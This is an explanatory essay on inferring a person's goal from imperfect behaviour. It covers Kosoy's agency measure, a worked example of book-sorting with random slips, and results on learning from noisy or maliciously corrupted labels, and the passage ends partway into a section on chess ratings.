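# Inferring a Goal from Imperfect Behaviour: Random Slips, Limited Computation and Hard Tasks

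## Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

Goal inference is working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists study it as revealed preference, and computer scientists study it as inverse reinforcement learning, which means recovering a reward from observed behaviour. The simplest theories in both fields assume that people choose whatever serves them best. People often don't, but others can usually still tell what they wanted.

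Suppose a chess player thinks for an hour, guards her pieces, sets a trap or two, and loses. Nobody watching would conclude that she wanted to lose, because she could have done that without the effort. She could have resigned on the first move or given away her queen, and almost any haphazard play would have lost to a competent opponent. Her moves make sense as an attempt to win, because they served that goal far better than haphazard moves would have, though her opponent's were better still. An observer who reasons this way compares what she did with what else she could have done, and pays much less attention to the result.

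A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet. The player's policy covers positions that never arose in this game, so one game shows only a small part of it. A utility function, or "goal" in everyday language, assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A rival goal is another goal that might explain the same behaviour. Perhaps the player wanted to lose, or to finish before the last train. A goal is identifiable if enough observation would distinguish it from its rivals. Watching her play on a free evening would rule out the train explanation. But if applause follows every win, watching more games would never distinguish a wish to win from a wish for the applause.

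### Slips, limited computation and hard tasks

A slip is an action that departs from what the person meant to do at that moment, as when a cook reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt. The cook would immediately say he hadn't meant to do it, and on another day he would have picked up the right jar.

A man with ten errands in town walks further than he needs to. Ten stops allow 3,628,800 orders, and he considered three or four of them before setting out. He made no slip in following the route he chose, but his search budget (how many steps or possibilities a person examines before acting) was too small for him to find the shortest one. Failures of this kind can be regular. If he always goes next to the nearest shop, he will make the same sort of detour every week, and a neighbour might wrongly infer that he dislikes long gaps between shops.

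A goalkeeper lets in most of a series of penalty kicks. He may have made no slip, and more thought would hardly have helped, because the ball arrives too soon for him to wait and see where it is going. Saving penalties is a hard task, meaning that most policies, including careful ones, often fail. An observer learns little about his goal from the failures alone, since a keeper who wanted only to save every shot would also concede most of them.

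A random slip, limited computation and a hard task can all contribute to a single bad outcome. A chess player who lost may have put a piece on the wrong square, looked two moves ahead when the position required four, and faced an opponent whom hardly anyone beats.

### Why optimality is the wrong test

The most direct way to infer a goal is to look for the one for which the observed behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy would have served that goal better. This method fails in two opposite ways.

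An observer who insists on optimality has to reject each sensible goal at the first mistake. Everyone makes mistakes, so no sensible goal is left. The man's route was not the shortest, so by this test he did not want a short route. It was not the prettiest or the shadiest either, which rules out those goals too. The cook's salt was not the best choice for any pudding that people would want to eat.

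For any person, the method also finds a goal that fits their behaviour perfectly. The cook's behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what he did, salt included, and 0 to every other course of events. This is a contrived goal, one built to reward whatever the person did, mistakes included. A goal can be contrived for a stone in the same way. Contrived beliefs can do the same with an ordinary goal, for example if the cook was convinced that touching the sugar would cause a catastrophe. A goal of total indifference, which gives everything the same number, fits too, because it makes every policy optimal.

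Relaxing the assumption of perfect behaviour solves half of this problem. In the Boltzmann model, the most common relaxation, a person picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The model therefore allows for mistakes, which strict optimality ruled out, but treats them as improbable. It doesn't rule out contrived goals, because a goal tailored to the cook's every movement can make those movements as probable as we like. The inference also needs some way to count this tailoring against a goal.

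### Kosoy's agency measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at CORAL, a small group working on a mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a formula for inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour. It treats agency as graded, meaning that a person pursues a goal to some measurable degree, rather than perfectly or not at all. The formula weighs how rare it is to serve the goal as well as this person does against how long a statement of the goal has to be.

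The second quantity, the description length or Kolmogorov complexity of an object, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

Kosoy's measure comes in several versions. The one that is easiest to work with, g′ ("g prime"), is

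g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂ ( 1 / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) ) − K(U, M) ]

- π is the policy under study, and π′ is another policy drawn at random. The draw favours simple policies: each extra bit in a policy's shortest program roughly halves its chance of coming up.
- U is a candidate goal. It must be a utility function that a program can evaluate, with values between 0 and 1.
- M stands for the agent's prior beliefs about the world. Formally it is a universal computer, in effect a programming language, and an agent with prior M gives more credence to worlds that have short programs in that language.
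- "Does at least as well" compares expected utility, the average value of U that a policy would obtain over all the worlds the prior allows, each weighted by its probability.
- K(U, M) is the description length of the goal and the prior together.
- "Max" means that the score comes from whichever pair of goal and prior makes the bracket largest.

Each halving of the probability adds one bit to the score, and each bit needed to state the goal and the prior subtracts one. For a single named goal, the expression in brackets is that goal's agency score. The comparison uses expected utility, so bad luck on the day does not affect it. The goalkeeper's way of diving is compared with other ways of diving at the same kicks, so it does not matter that most kicks go in.

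A sudoku with 30 printed digits has 51 blanks and one solution. A policy that filled each blank with one of the nine digits, chosen uniformly at random, would find the solution on average once in 9⁵¹ attempts, so a correct solution is worth about 162 bits. Suppose the rules of sudoku take 300 bits to state, and ignore the prior. Someone who solves a single puzzle then scores about 162 − 300, or −138 bits, which is not enough evidence on its own to credit them with the goal. Someone who solves ten scores about 1,617 − 300, or 1,317 bits, because the 300 bits are subtracted only once.

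An even draw makes such sums easier, but Kosoy's draw favours simple policies so that trivial behaviour doesn't count as strong agency. A stone might have been able to move or stay still at each of a thousand moments, and stayed still every time. An even draw has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing that behaviour, and "stay still" is a short goal to state, so the stone would count as a formidable agent. When simple policies are more probable, "do nothing" is one of the most likely, so it is no longer rare. No policy can score much more than its own description length, because the draw always has some chance of picking that policy.

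The contrived goal scores no better than the stone. Only policies that behave just like π satisfy a goal built to reward exactly what π does, so the chance of drawing one is about 2 to the power −K(π), and the first term comes to about K(π) bits. But stating that goal means spelling out π, which also takes about K(π) bits, so the difference is about zero, however intricate the behaviour. *PreDCA* (2022), a plain-language account of Kosoy's protocol for an AI system to work out whom it serves and what that person wants, gives the example of a table. The table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, but that goal takes a very long description.

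Since a contrived goal is always available, no policy scores much below zero either. A policy scores well above zero only if some goal is far shorter to describe than the behaviour that achieves it. "Checkmate the opponent's king" takes one line to state, but learning to do it regularly takes years. Kosoy's early account of the measure used Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing by its beliefs and desires. A high score means that the intentional stance describes the policy efficiently. If the goal is to lose, nearly every random policy does at least as well as the losing chess player's, so the probability is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the length of the goal's description brings the score below zero. If the goal is to win, very few random policies match what she would achieve on average, even though she lost one game.

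### The other versions, and what a score means as evidence

Kosoy's main version, g, has the same second term and a different first one. In place of the rarity of policies that do at least as well as π, it takes the description length of the simplest such policy:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ], with the minimum over policies π′ that do at least as well as π

g is the length of the shortest program that would match this person at the goal, minus the length of the goal and the prior. A policy whose shortest program is k bits long comes up in the random draw with a chance of about 2 to the power −k. The chance of drawing any adequate policy is at least the chance of drawing the simplest one, so g′ cannot exceed g by more than a constant. g′ can be lower than g if a great many complicated policies also do well enough and are together more likely to be drawn than the simplest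 one. Whether the difference is ever more than a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers g because there are policies whose g comes close to their own description length, the most that any policy could get, and she does not know whether the same holds for g′.

A third version, g″, averages 1/Pr over all goals and priors instead of searching for the single best goal. It gives more weight to the simple ones and takes the logarithm of the average. A policy that serves several simple goals fairly well gets credit for all of them.

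These numbers are inexact because description length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can shift every score by some constant. A score of five bits therefore means little, and the measure is informative only when the score is large. For the same reason, we can say only that a contrived goal scores about zero.

The same quantities yield a probability for each goal. In *PreDCA* the probability that an agent has goal U is proportional to 2 to the power −K(U), divided by the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U. The logarithm of that expression is the agency score for U, with the prior beliefs held fixed. So if one goal scores ten bits more than a rival, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable, and a gap between two scores can serve as bits of evidence: the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier an observation is under one hypothesis than under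 another. (Strictly, part of the gap comes from one goal being simpler than the other, and an observer would have held that against the longer goal before seeing any behaviour.)

The division makes sense if a person with goal U reaches a certain standard of success, and their goal does not favour any one of the policies that meet that standard over the others. The fewer policies meet it, the more strongly U predicts the one that the observer saw. This is a crude picture of a person, but it allows for imperfection without explaining its source. Slips, short searches and hard tasks are all treated in the same way, as lowering the standard that the policy reaches.

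Even if one goal scores high, other goals may score just as high. Kosoy has offered conjectures about this, one of which turned out to be false as she first stated it.

### From a short post to the 2023 agenda

The idea began as a short forum post in which Kosoy asked whether behaviour alone could show that an agent has goals, and what those goals are. She rejected the optimality test because any behaviour can pass it given a contrived goal or contrived beliefs. She then considered requiring the goal and the prior to be much simpler than the policy. But "the best policy for goal U given prior M" is itself a description of a policy, and it is hardly longer than the descriptions of U and M. If a program can carry out that description, the best policy is never much more complex than its goal and prior, so it cannot meet the requirement.

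The sudoku solver raises the same problem. A program that tries every filling until one satisfies the rules is barely longer than the rules themselves. Under a draw that favours short programs, it is therefore only slightly less probable than a program as short as the description of the goal, and most of the 1,317 bits disappear.

Kosoy's first answer was to count computation as well as length. She described a measure that combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory it uses while acting, and the time and memory it uses beforehand. The measure takes the logarithm of each time, so a blind search through every string of n bits adds about as much as writing out n bits. Trying every way to fill in one sudoku would then add roughly 162 bits, the same as writing out the solution. Cleverer methods score lower, and the measure uses the lowest-scoring method that works.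 By this measure, a policy shows agency when its goal is simple to state but takes long instructions or long calculation to achieve.

Kosoy then noticed that the version without computing costs could be kept after all. The prior in her formula covers every world that a program could generate, and no program can calculate exact expectations over all of them. Programs can therefore only approximate the best policy given that prior. If no program achieves a policy's goal as well as the policy does, the policy's g is infinite, and she calls it perfectly goal-directed.

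The form with a random draw appeared in November 2021 in Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents that treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about. She defined the "physicalist intelligence" of a program as minus the logarithm of the chance that a random policy incurs no greater loss than the program's own policy. She took the goal, the prior and the distribution of random policies as given, so she had no description length to subtract. The score could not be infinite in that setting, though she expected agents with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist. *PreDCA* then subtracts the complexity of the goal. In April 2023, in a long overview of her research programme, Kosoy combined these pieces into g, g′ and g″, which include the search over goals and priors.

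A reader of the overview objected that g could still underrate some real optimisers. Planning algorithms that approximate the best policy can be short programs, and running one for an absurdly long time can make the approximation extremely good while adding almost nothing to the program's length. Such a policy might pursue its goal very successfully and still get a low score. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it was why she regards the version that ignores the computation a policy requires as a toy model; a realistic version would have to include it. The objection matters for people too, since much of the difficulty of chess or a round of errands lies in the calculation, which such a measure ignores.

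She does not appear to have published a revised measure since. Her posts from April 2023 to April 2025 include video lectures on the programme and new work on decision-making under uncertainty, but none of their titles mentions a new version of the measure. Kosoy's undated funding proposal for her group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main areas of current work, none of which is the agency measure: how learners exploit regularities made of reusable parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and situations with several agents.

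*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts maximum causal entropy, a technique from inverse reinforcement learning that models an agent as choosing as randomly as it can while still reaching a given level of success. The resulting measure works for a known utility function or for a whole class of candidates, and the paper supplies algorithms for computing it. That is a practical advantage over g, since no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. In biology, *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines the efficiency of an organism's search as the base-10 logarithm of the resources a random walk would use divided by the resources the organism uses. An amoeba that reaches its food with a thousandth of the resources of a random walk therefore scores 3. This resembles the first half of Kosoy's formula, with resources in place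 of rarity. But it doesn't include the second half, which deducts the length of the goal, so whoever applies it has to choose a sensible goal beforehand. Similarly, when MacDermott and colleagues' measure is applied to a class of candidate goals, it excludes contrived ones only if the researcher leaves them out of the class.

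## A worked example: one hundred choices with random slips

Suppose a woman is sorting 100 books into two boxes, one to keep and one to give away. Her goal is to keep the books printed before 1950 and give away the rest. She puts 90 books in the right box and 10 in the wrong one. The 10 mistakes are slips, meaning that she knew the right box each time but put the book in the other one. An observer who can see the books and the boxes but can't ask her anything tries to infer her goal.

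### Scoring her goal and a rival

A goal's agency score depends on how rare it is to serve that goal at least as well as she does. With 100 two-way choices the observer can simply count. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort the books, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Write C(100, 10) for the number of ways to pick 10 books out of 100. It is also the number of sortings with exactly 10 mistakes, about 1.73 × 10¹³. Adding the sortings with nine mistakes, eight, and so on down to none brings the total to about 1.94 × 10¹³. If every sorting counts equally, the share that serve her goal at least as well as hers did is

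[C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 10)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 / (6.5 × 10¹⁶)

The base-2 logarithm of 6.5 × 10¹⁶ is about 55.9, so her goal scores 55.9 bits before the observer subtracts anything for the goal's length. Someone who tossed a coin for each book would do as well about once in 65 million billion attempts.

A rival goal might be to keep the hardbacks and give away the paperbacks. It takes about as long to state as the true goal, so the lengths cancel when the observer compares the two goals. Old books tend to be hardbacks, so suppose that 80 of the 100 books go in the same box under either goal. The other 20, which are old paperbacks and new hardbacks, form the disagreement set.

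Suppose that slips are independent, with a 10% chance at each book. On average, 8 of the 10 slips will fall among the 80 agreed books and 2 among the 20 disputed ones. She then matches both goals on 72 of the agreed books. On the disputed books she follows her own goal 18 times and the rival twice, because there are only two boxes and each slip puts the book where the rival goal would. The rival therefore matches 72 + 2 = 74 of her choices. About one sorting in 1.2 million matches the rival on 74 books or more, so the rival is worth 20.2 bits.

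If the observer had considered only the rival goal, hardbacks, its score of 20.2 bits would look impressive. That score comes from the rival's overlap with the true goal. The observer can discover this only by also scoring the true goal, which gets 35.7 bits more.

An observer who already knew that she slips on one book in ten would have even stronger evidence of her goal. (The Boltzmann model gives her a fixed slip rate like this if every book matters to her equally.) Each disputed book she sorts by age is nine times as likely if her goal is to sort by age as it is if her goal is to sort by binding. That is 3.2 bits of evidence for age, and each disputed book she sorts by binding cancels the same amount. With 18 sorted by age and 2 by binding, the balance is about 51 bits in favour of age. The gap between the agency scores is smaller because the score assumes no particular slip rate. In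 effect, it evaluates the binding goal at a slip rate of 26 books in 100, which makes her record less improbable under that goal.

### Moving the slips

So far the slips have fallen evenly over the books. The table shows what happens if they gather in the disagreement set.

| Slips | Choices matching the true goal | Choices matching the rival | Score of the true goal | Score of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
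| 10, of which 2 on disputed books | 90 | 74 | 55.9 bits | 20.2 bits |
| 10, all on disputed books | 90 | 90 | 55.9 bits | 55.9 bits |
| 15, all on disputed books | 85 | 95 | 41.9 bits | 73.8 bits |

If she slips on 10 of the 20 disputed books, the evidence favours neither goal, although she still gets 90 books right. If she slipped on 15 of them, the observer would conclude, by a margin of 32 bits, that she was sorting by binding.

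The rule behind the table follows from counting matches. Let D be the disagreement set, |D| the number of choices in it, and s the number of slips among them. Choices outside D add the same number of matches to both goals. Inside D, the true goal gets |D| − s matches and the rival gets s. A goal with more matches scores higher because fewer sortings would match it as well. So, between two goals that are equally long to state, the true goal wins exactly when s is less than half of |D|, meaning that most of her choices in D match it.

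The overall slip rate doesn't appear in this rule. Another thirty slips among the 80 books on which the two goals agree would lower both scores and leave their order unchanged. Even a very accurate sorter can mislead the observer about a rival that differs on only a few books. "Keep the books printed before 1951" differs from her true goal only on books from 1950. If she owns one such book and slips on it, that rival matches one more of her choices than the true goal does. The observer will then get her cut-off date wrong by a year, a small error that is hard to avoid.

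### How often chance reverses the order

If the slips are independent and the disagreement set has 20 books, the rival goal ties with or beats the true goal only when at least 10 of the 20 choices are slips. At a slip rate of 10%, this happens about 7 times in a million. Nine in ten of those cases are ties, so the rival wins less than once in a million.

A formula due to Wassily Hoeffding covers other numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of many independent trials strays far from its expected value. Write ε for the slip rate. For the order to fail, the share of slips in D has to exceed its expected value ε by at least ½ − ε, and the chance of that is at most

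exp(−2|D|(½ − ε)²)

With 20 disputed books and a slip rate of 10%, the bound is exp(−6.4), or about 0.0017. That is more than 200 times the exact figure, because the inequality holds for every kind of bounded trial and doesn't use the fact that slips at a rate of 10% vary less than coin tosses. The bound still shows how the risk of error falls with more evidence and rises with the slip rate. Doubling the number of disputed books to 40 squares the bound, to about 3 in a million. At a slip rate of 40%, the bound for 20 books is 0.67, which is too weak to be useful, and the observer needs about 230 disputed books to get it down to 1%. At 50%, her choices contain no information about her goal, and the bound is 1 however many books she sorts.

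An observer usually has more than one rival to worry about. There are at most 2ᵏ goals that take exactly k bits to state. The chance that any of them ties with the truth or beats it is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each differs from the true goal on at least |D| choices, the bound becomes

2ᵏ · exp(−2|D|(½ − ε)²)

This holds even if the rivals resemble each other. To keep the total chance of a mistake below δ, it is enough that

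|D| ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2(½ − ε)²)

At a slip rate of 10%, the observer needs a little over two more disputed choices for each extra bit of description, which doubles the number of rivals. With about a million rivals (k = 20), the observer needs 58 disputed choices per rival to be 99% sure of beating all of them. If a fifth of the books are disputed for a typical rival, the observer must watch her sort about 290.

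So having many rival goals does little harm as long as they are short to state and differ from the true goal on enough books. But every possible sorting of the 100 books is perfect under some goal. If k rises to 100, the list of rivals is long enough to include all of these goals, even the one under which every choice she made, slips included, was correct.

### The cost of writing mistakes into a goal

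That last rival, the contrived goal, rewards exactly the sorting she produced. Hers is the only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sortings that satisfies it perfectly, so it scores 100 bits before the deduction for length, about 44 more than the true goal.

The observer then has to subtract the bits needed to state it. Listing the right box for all 100 books would take 100 bits and cancel the whole score. A shorter description builds on the true goal: "keep the books printed before 1950, except that these ten go the other way". The only extra bits are those needed to specify which ten.

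Computer scientists have priced lists of exceptions like this one. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, wanted a way to choose between a simple rule that makes some errors on the data and an elaborate rule that makes none. They imagined two people with copies of the same table, one of whom lacks the last column, which gives the class of each item. The other has to send that column in as few bits as possible, and may do it by sending a rule followed by a list of the rule's exceptions. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. To send the exceptions, the sender first says how many there are and then which of the possible sets of that size is the right one. For k exceptions among n items, where k could be anything from 0 to n, the cost is

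log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k)

For 10 slips among 100 books, this comes to 6.7 + 44.0 bits, or 50.6 bits when the unrounded terms are added. The contrived goal gains 44.1 bits and loses 50.6, a net loss of 6.5 bits.

The margin would be narrow with other numbers too. The contrived goal's gain is the logarithm of the number of sortings with at most k mistakes. Those sortings fall into k + 1 groups, one for each number of mistakes from 0 to k. As long as k is no more than half of n, the last group is the largest, so the total is at most (k + 1) · C(n, k). The extra description length needed to list the slips is the logarithm of (n + 1) · C(n, k), which is at least as large as the gain. The contrived goal therefore never beats the true goal, whether she makes one slip or fifty, and never loses by more than the number of bits needed to state how many slips there were. If the observer already knew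 how many there were, the two goals in this example would score within a fifth of a bit of each other.

Treating only some of the slips as part of the goal doesn't help. A goal that includes one slip matches 91 of her choices and improves the fit by 3.2 bits, but specifying which of the 100 books it was takes 6.6 bits. A goal that includes five slips improves the fit by 17.9 bits, but specifying which five takes 26.2 bits.

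A margin of 6.5 bits is not decisive by itself, since a different code or programming language could change the result by that much. But the contrived goal, which scores almost as well, is nearly the same as the true one. It differs only on the ten books she has already missorted, so its exceptions don't help with the next hundred. Quinlan and Rivest wanted short messages for the same practical reason. A rule that fits every known case also fits the accidents of the data, so it is often worse at classifying new cases than a smaller rule that gets some known cases wrong.

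Now suppose that the ten slips were on the first ten books, perhaps because she misread the labels on the boxes and noticed at the eleventh. "The other way round for the first ten" is a short instruction. Even if we allow a generous 15 bits for it, the contrived goal gains 44 bits and so wins by about 29. The observer would then absurdly conclude that she wanted the first ten books sorted backwards, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

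Random slips almost never allow such a short cut. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ sets of ten books, but fewer than 2³⁴ (about 1.72 × 10¹⁰) messages of 33 bits or less. In any code that the observer fixes in advance, fewer than one set in a thousand has a description that short, so a contrived goal can save 11 bits or more only that rarely. Errors are unstructured when no description of them is much shorter than a list. Random slips are nearly always unstructured, so the observer can safely leave them out of the goal and treat them as mistakes.

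The slips that favoured the hardback rival were also structured. Specifying which 15 of the 100 books were slips takes 57.8 bits, not counting the bits needed to give the number of slips. If all 15 are among the 20 books on which the two goals disagree, an observer who knows both goals only has to specify which 15 of those 20 were slips, which takes 13.9 bits. A simple rival that fits the choices much better than the true goal therefore also provides a short description of where the mistakes are. The exceptions are rivals that differ from the true goal on only one or two books, because a single slip can favour one of them without forming any pattern.

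### More than two options

If a woman choosing between two boxes is wrong more often than right, she looks as if she wanted the opposite, but with more options she can be wrong most of the time and still leave no doubt about her goal.

Suppose she is putting the books on 31 shelves, and each book has one right shelf under her goal. She gets only 40% right, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other 30 shelves, so each wrong shelf gets 2%. Under a rival goal, 20 of the books have a different right shelf. For each of those books, she uses the true goal's shelf 40% of the time and the rival's 2% of the time, so the odds favour the true goal by 20 to 1. The odds were only 9 to 1 in the two-box example, even though she was right 90% of the time.

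She will choose neither of the two shelves for 58% of the disputed books, though, and those choices don't help the observer decide between the goals. Over 20 disputed books, she can expect to choose the true goal's shelf eight times and the rival's less than once. The chance that the rival ties or wins is roughly 1 in 1,000, which is higher than with two boxes but still small.

By the same count, now over 31¹⁰⁰ arrangements, getting 40 books right is worth about 107 bits, nearly twice as much as getting 90 right with two boxes. Random shelving would put only about three books in the right place. She matches the rival on about 32 books, which is worth about 75 bits.

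The majority rule therefore has to change slightly. With many options, the true goal wins if her choices match it more often than they match the rival, even if those matches are not a majority of the disputed choices. The true goal can lose if too many of her mistakes fit the same rival. If all 60 misplaced books had gone one shelf to the left of where they belonged, "one shelf to the left" would match 60 of her choices, and the true goal only 40.

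### What equal weighting leaves out

These sums count every sorting of the books equally, but Kosoy's measure gives simple policies more weight, which would change the result. The rule "keep it if it was printed before 1950" is a short program that sorts all 100 books without a mistake. The first part of the score can't be much more than that program's length, and stating the goal takes about as many bits. Sorting books by date is therefore too easy to show much agency by Kosoy's measure, and the true goal would score near zero.

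The example is closer to an older and simpler measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed counting the possible outcomes an agent would rank at least as high as the one it got, as a share of all outcomes. The example does this for sortings of the books, ranked by how many books are in the right box. The measure suits a small example because anyone can check it, but success at a dull task also gets a top score if there are many ways to fail at it.

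The majority rule doesn't depend on the weighting in the same way. An observer only has to count the choices on which she sides with each goal, and doesn't have to give any policy a probability.

### Random errors in the theory of learning

Machine learning theorists proved results of this kind in the 1980s while studying how a learner can find the rule behind examples labelled yes or no when some of the labels are wrong. If the examples are books, the labels are her choices of box and the rule is her goal, this is the observer's problem.

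Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrated random labelling errors with a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers. The official searches each traveller and records the result as a label, but sometimes overlooks a hidden stash or catches an innocent person carrying goods that someone else hid in their luggage. In their model, each label is reversed independently with the same probability, which must be below one half. Their method chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

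The method works because random errors keep the rules in order. Suppose that a rule differs from the true one on a share d of the examples, and keep ε for the error rate. The rule disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − ε), or because the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)ε. Together these come to

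ε + d(1 − 2ε)

For the hardback rival, d is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, so the sum is 0.26, which agrees with the 74 matches out of 100. The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees only at the rate ε. As long as ε is below one half, every increase in d raises the disagreement rate. Noise multiplies the gaps between the rules' disagreement rates by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change their order. Diochnos (2026) points out in the survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the best candidate rule still comes first even if none is exactly right.

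Angluin and Laird then worked out how many examples are enough. Write a for the share of examples on which the learner may still be wrong, N for the number of candidate rules, ε_b for a known upper limit on the error rate, and δ for the acceptable chance of failure. (The literature mostly uses ε for what is here called a, and η for the error rate.) If the true rule is among the candidates, the learner needs at most

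m = 2 / (a²(1 − 2ε_b)²) · ln(2N/δ)

examples. Any rule that then has the fewest disagreements will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on less than a share a of future examples. The learner may end up with "before 1951" instead of "before 1950", and the theorem counts that as success if books from 1950 are rare enough.

For a million rivals, a tolerance of 20%, an error rate of 10% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,500 examples, compared with the estimate of 290 for the books. The theorem's figure is higher because its proof ensures that the observed disagreement rate of every rule is close to its true value, whereas the learner only has to rank the true rule above the bad ones. Laird had already found a better bound in his 1987 dissertation, which grows with 1/a instead of 1/a².

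The learner doesn't need to know the error rate beforehand. The true rule disagrees with the labels at rate ε on average, and no rule is expected to do better, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of ε. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with an upper bound of 1/4 on the error rate, then raises it to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. It stops when some rule disagrees with the labels clearly less often than the current bound. An observer of the books could estimate her slip rate the same way. The best simple goal fails to match 10 of her 100 choices, so she probably slips about one time in ten.

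But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take a long time. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-complete even for a simple family of rules, those that require every feature on a list to be present. No one knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem. For this family and some others, they and later researchers found fast methods that avoid the search and still give an accurate rule.

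Everything so far assumes that the error rate is the same for every item. Angluin and Laird give an example in which it varies. There are two kinds of item, one making up 10% of the examples and the other 90%, and the true label for both is yes. The labels are wrong 60% of the time for the rare kind and 48% of the time for the common kind. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A false rule, yes for the common kind and no for the rare one, disagrees with only 47.2%, although fewer than half of all the labels are wrong. The two rules differ only on the rare kind, where the majority of labels are wrong and so favour the false rule. If the error rate varies but stays below one half for every item (Massart noise), the true rule disagrees with the fewest labels on average.

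### Malicious errors

The opposite assumption is that an adversary chooses the errors to do as much harm as possible. Kearns and Li studied this case in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, using a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had introduced. At each step, with some fixed probability, the adversary replaces the example's item and label with anything he likes. He knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far.

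Kearns and Li proved that no method of learning can then reach a tolerance of a unless the error rate is below

a / (1 + a)

The limit holds however much data and computation the learner has. To reach 90% accuracy, the learner needs data with an error rate below about 10%. If the errors are random, any rate below 50% is low enough.

The proof uses two rival goals, sorting by age and sorting by binding. Suppose that the disputed books, old paperbacks and new hardbacks, make up a fifth of her library, so that a is 0.2. Suppose also that a prankster wrote one in six of the entries in the observer's notes, which is exactly the limit for a = 0.2. Out of 600 entries, 500 are genuine, and 100 of those are for disputed books, which she sorted by age. The prankster uses his 100 entries to invent disputed books that she sorted by binding, so the observer now has 100 disputed books sorted each way.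 If she had been sorting by binding, the prankster could have invented 100 that she sorted by age, and the notes would look the same. An observer who names the right goal in one case will therefore name the wrong one in the other. If the prankster controls more than one entry in six, he can fill in the extra ones truthfully and produce the same notes.

Below this limit, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements can still tell the goals apart. Angluin and Laird noted that the true rule disagrees with at most a share ε of the examples, while a rule that is wrong on a share a of genuine examples disagrees with at least a share a(1 − ε). The true rule therefore has fewer disagreements as long as ε < a(1 − ε), or equivalently ε < a/(1 + a), which is the limit at which every method fails.

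The adversary's strength comes from controlling where the errors fall. Diochnos describes an adversary without that control, who may change labels but not items, and only at examples picked by the toss of a weighted coin. A theorem by Robert Sloan shows that the number of examples that was enough against random errors is also enough against him. The most harm he can do is to reverse every label he is allowed to change, which only produces random errors. Each time he leaves one of those labels correct, the true rule disagrees with one fewer label, and any rival rule disagrees with at most one fewer.

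If the adversary can instead choose which examples to relabel, he needs to change very few. Diochnos constructs a case in which changing slightly more than a/2 of the labels makes the rule with the fewest disagreements wrong on a share a of the examples. The adversary reverses just over half of the labels in the disputed part and leaves the others alone. The same arithmetic applies to the two boxes of books. A fifth of the books are in dispute, and half of that is 10%, which is why ten slips in the disagreement set were just enough for a tie. No adversary chooses a person's real errors, but some of them fit a rival goal, and those do similar damage.

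A learner who can't separate two rules can still limit the harm by answering at random where they disagree. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) settled how much this helps against malicious errors. A learner who must give one fixed answer for each item can't guarantee an error below about ε/(1 − ε), which is Kearns and Li's limit rearranged to give the error. Answering at random, with suitable probabilities, can halve that error, and no method can do better. This result answered a question that other researchers had left open in 1999. For the observer whose notes are one-sixth false, the lowest error he can guarantee falls from 20% to 10%, because he tosses a coin for each disputed book and is right on about half of them whichever goal she has. He still can't tell whether she cares about the age of her books or their bindings.

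## Chess players who lose

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost a match to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo by four games to one. Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat* that Lee Sedol insisted the program was not yet superior to humans, which suggests he had been trying to win.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that when Lee Sedol lost to the Go program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and that AlphaGo could sometimes detect this. An observer who assumed that Lee was perfectly rational would have to infer that he wanted to lose. Russell thinks it more reasonable to infer that Lee wanted to win but couldn't always calculate the right move. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) extends the point to chess, where anyone who loses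 a game has made a move that led to a forced loss.

Such moves are common even among experts. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) counts a move as an error if it costs the player more than three points. Professionals made almost no errors in their first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to 5–10% in the middle of the game and nearly 15% towards the end. Treating each error as a sign that the player wants to lose would imply that professionals want to lose more as the game goes on, which is implausible.

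Russell concludes that an observer has to know something about how people think. But a count of the good and bad moves and a rough idea of how easy it was to make a mistake give the observer much of what they need to tell whether a player wanted to win or lose.

### What a lost game shows

Chess players have Elo ratings, numbers calculated from their past results. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, is

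1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

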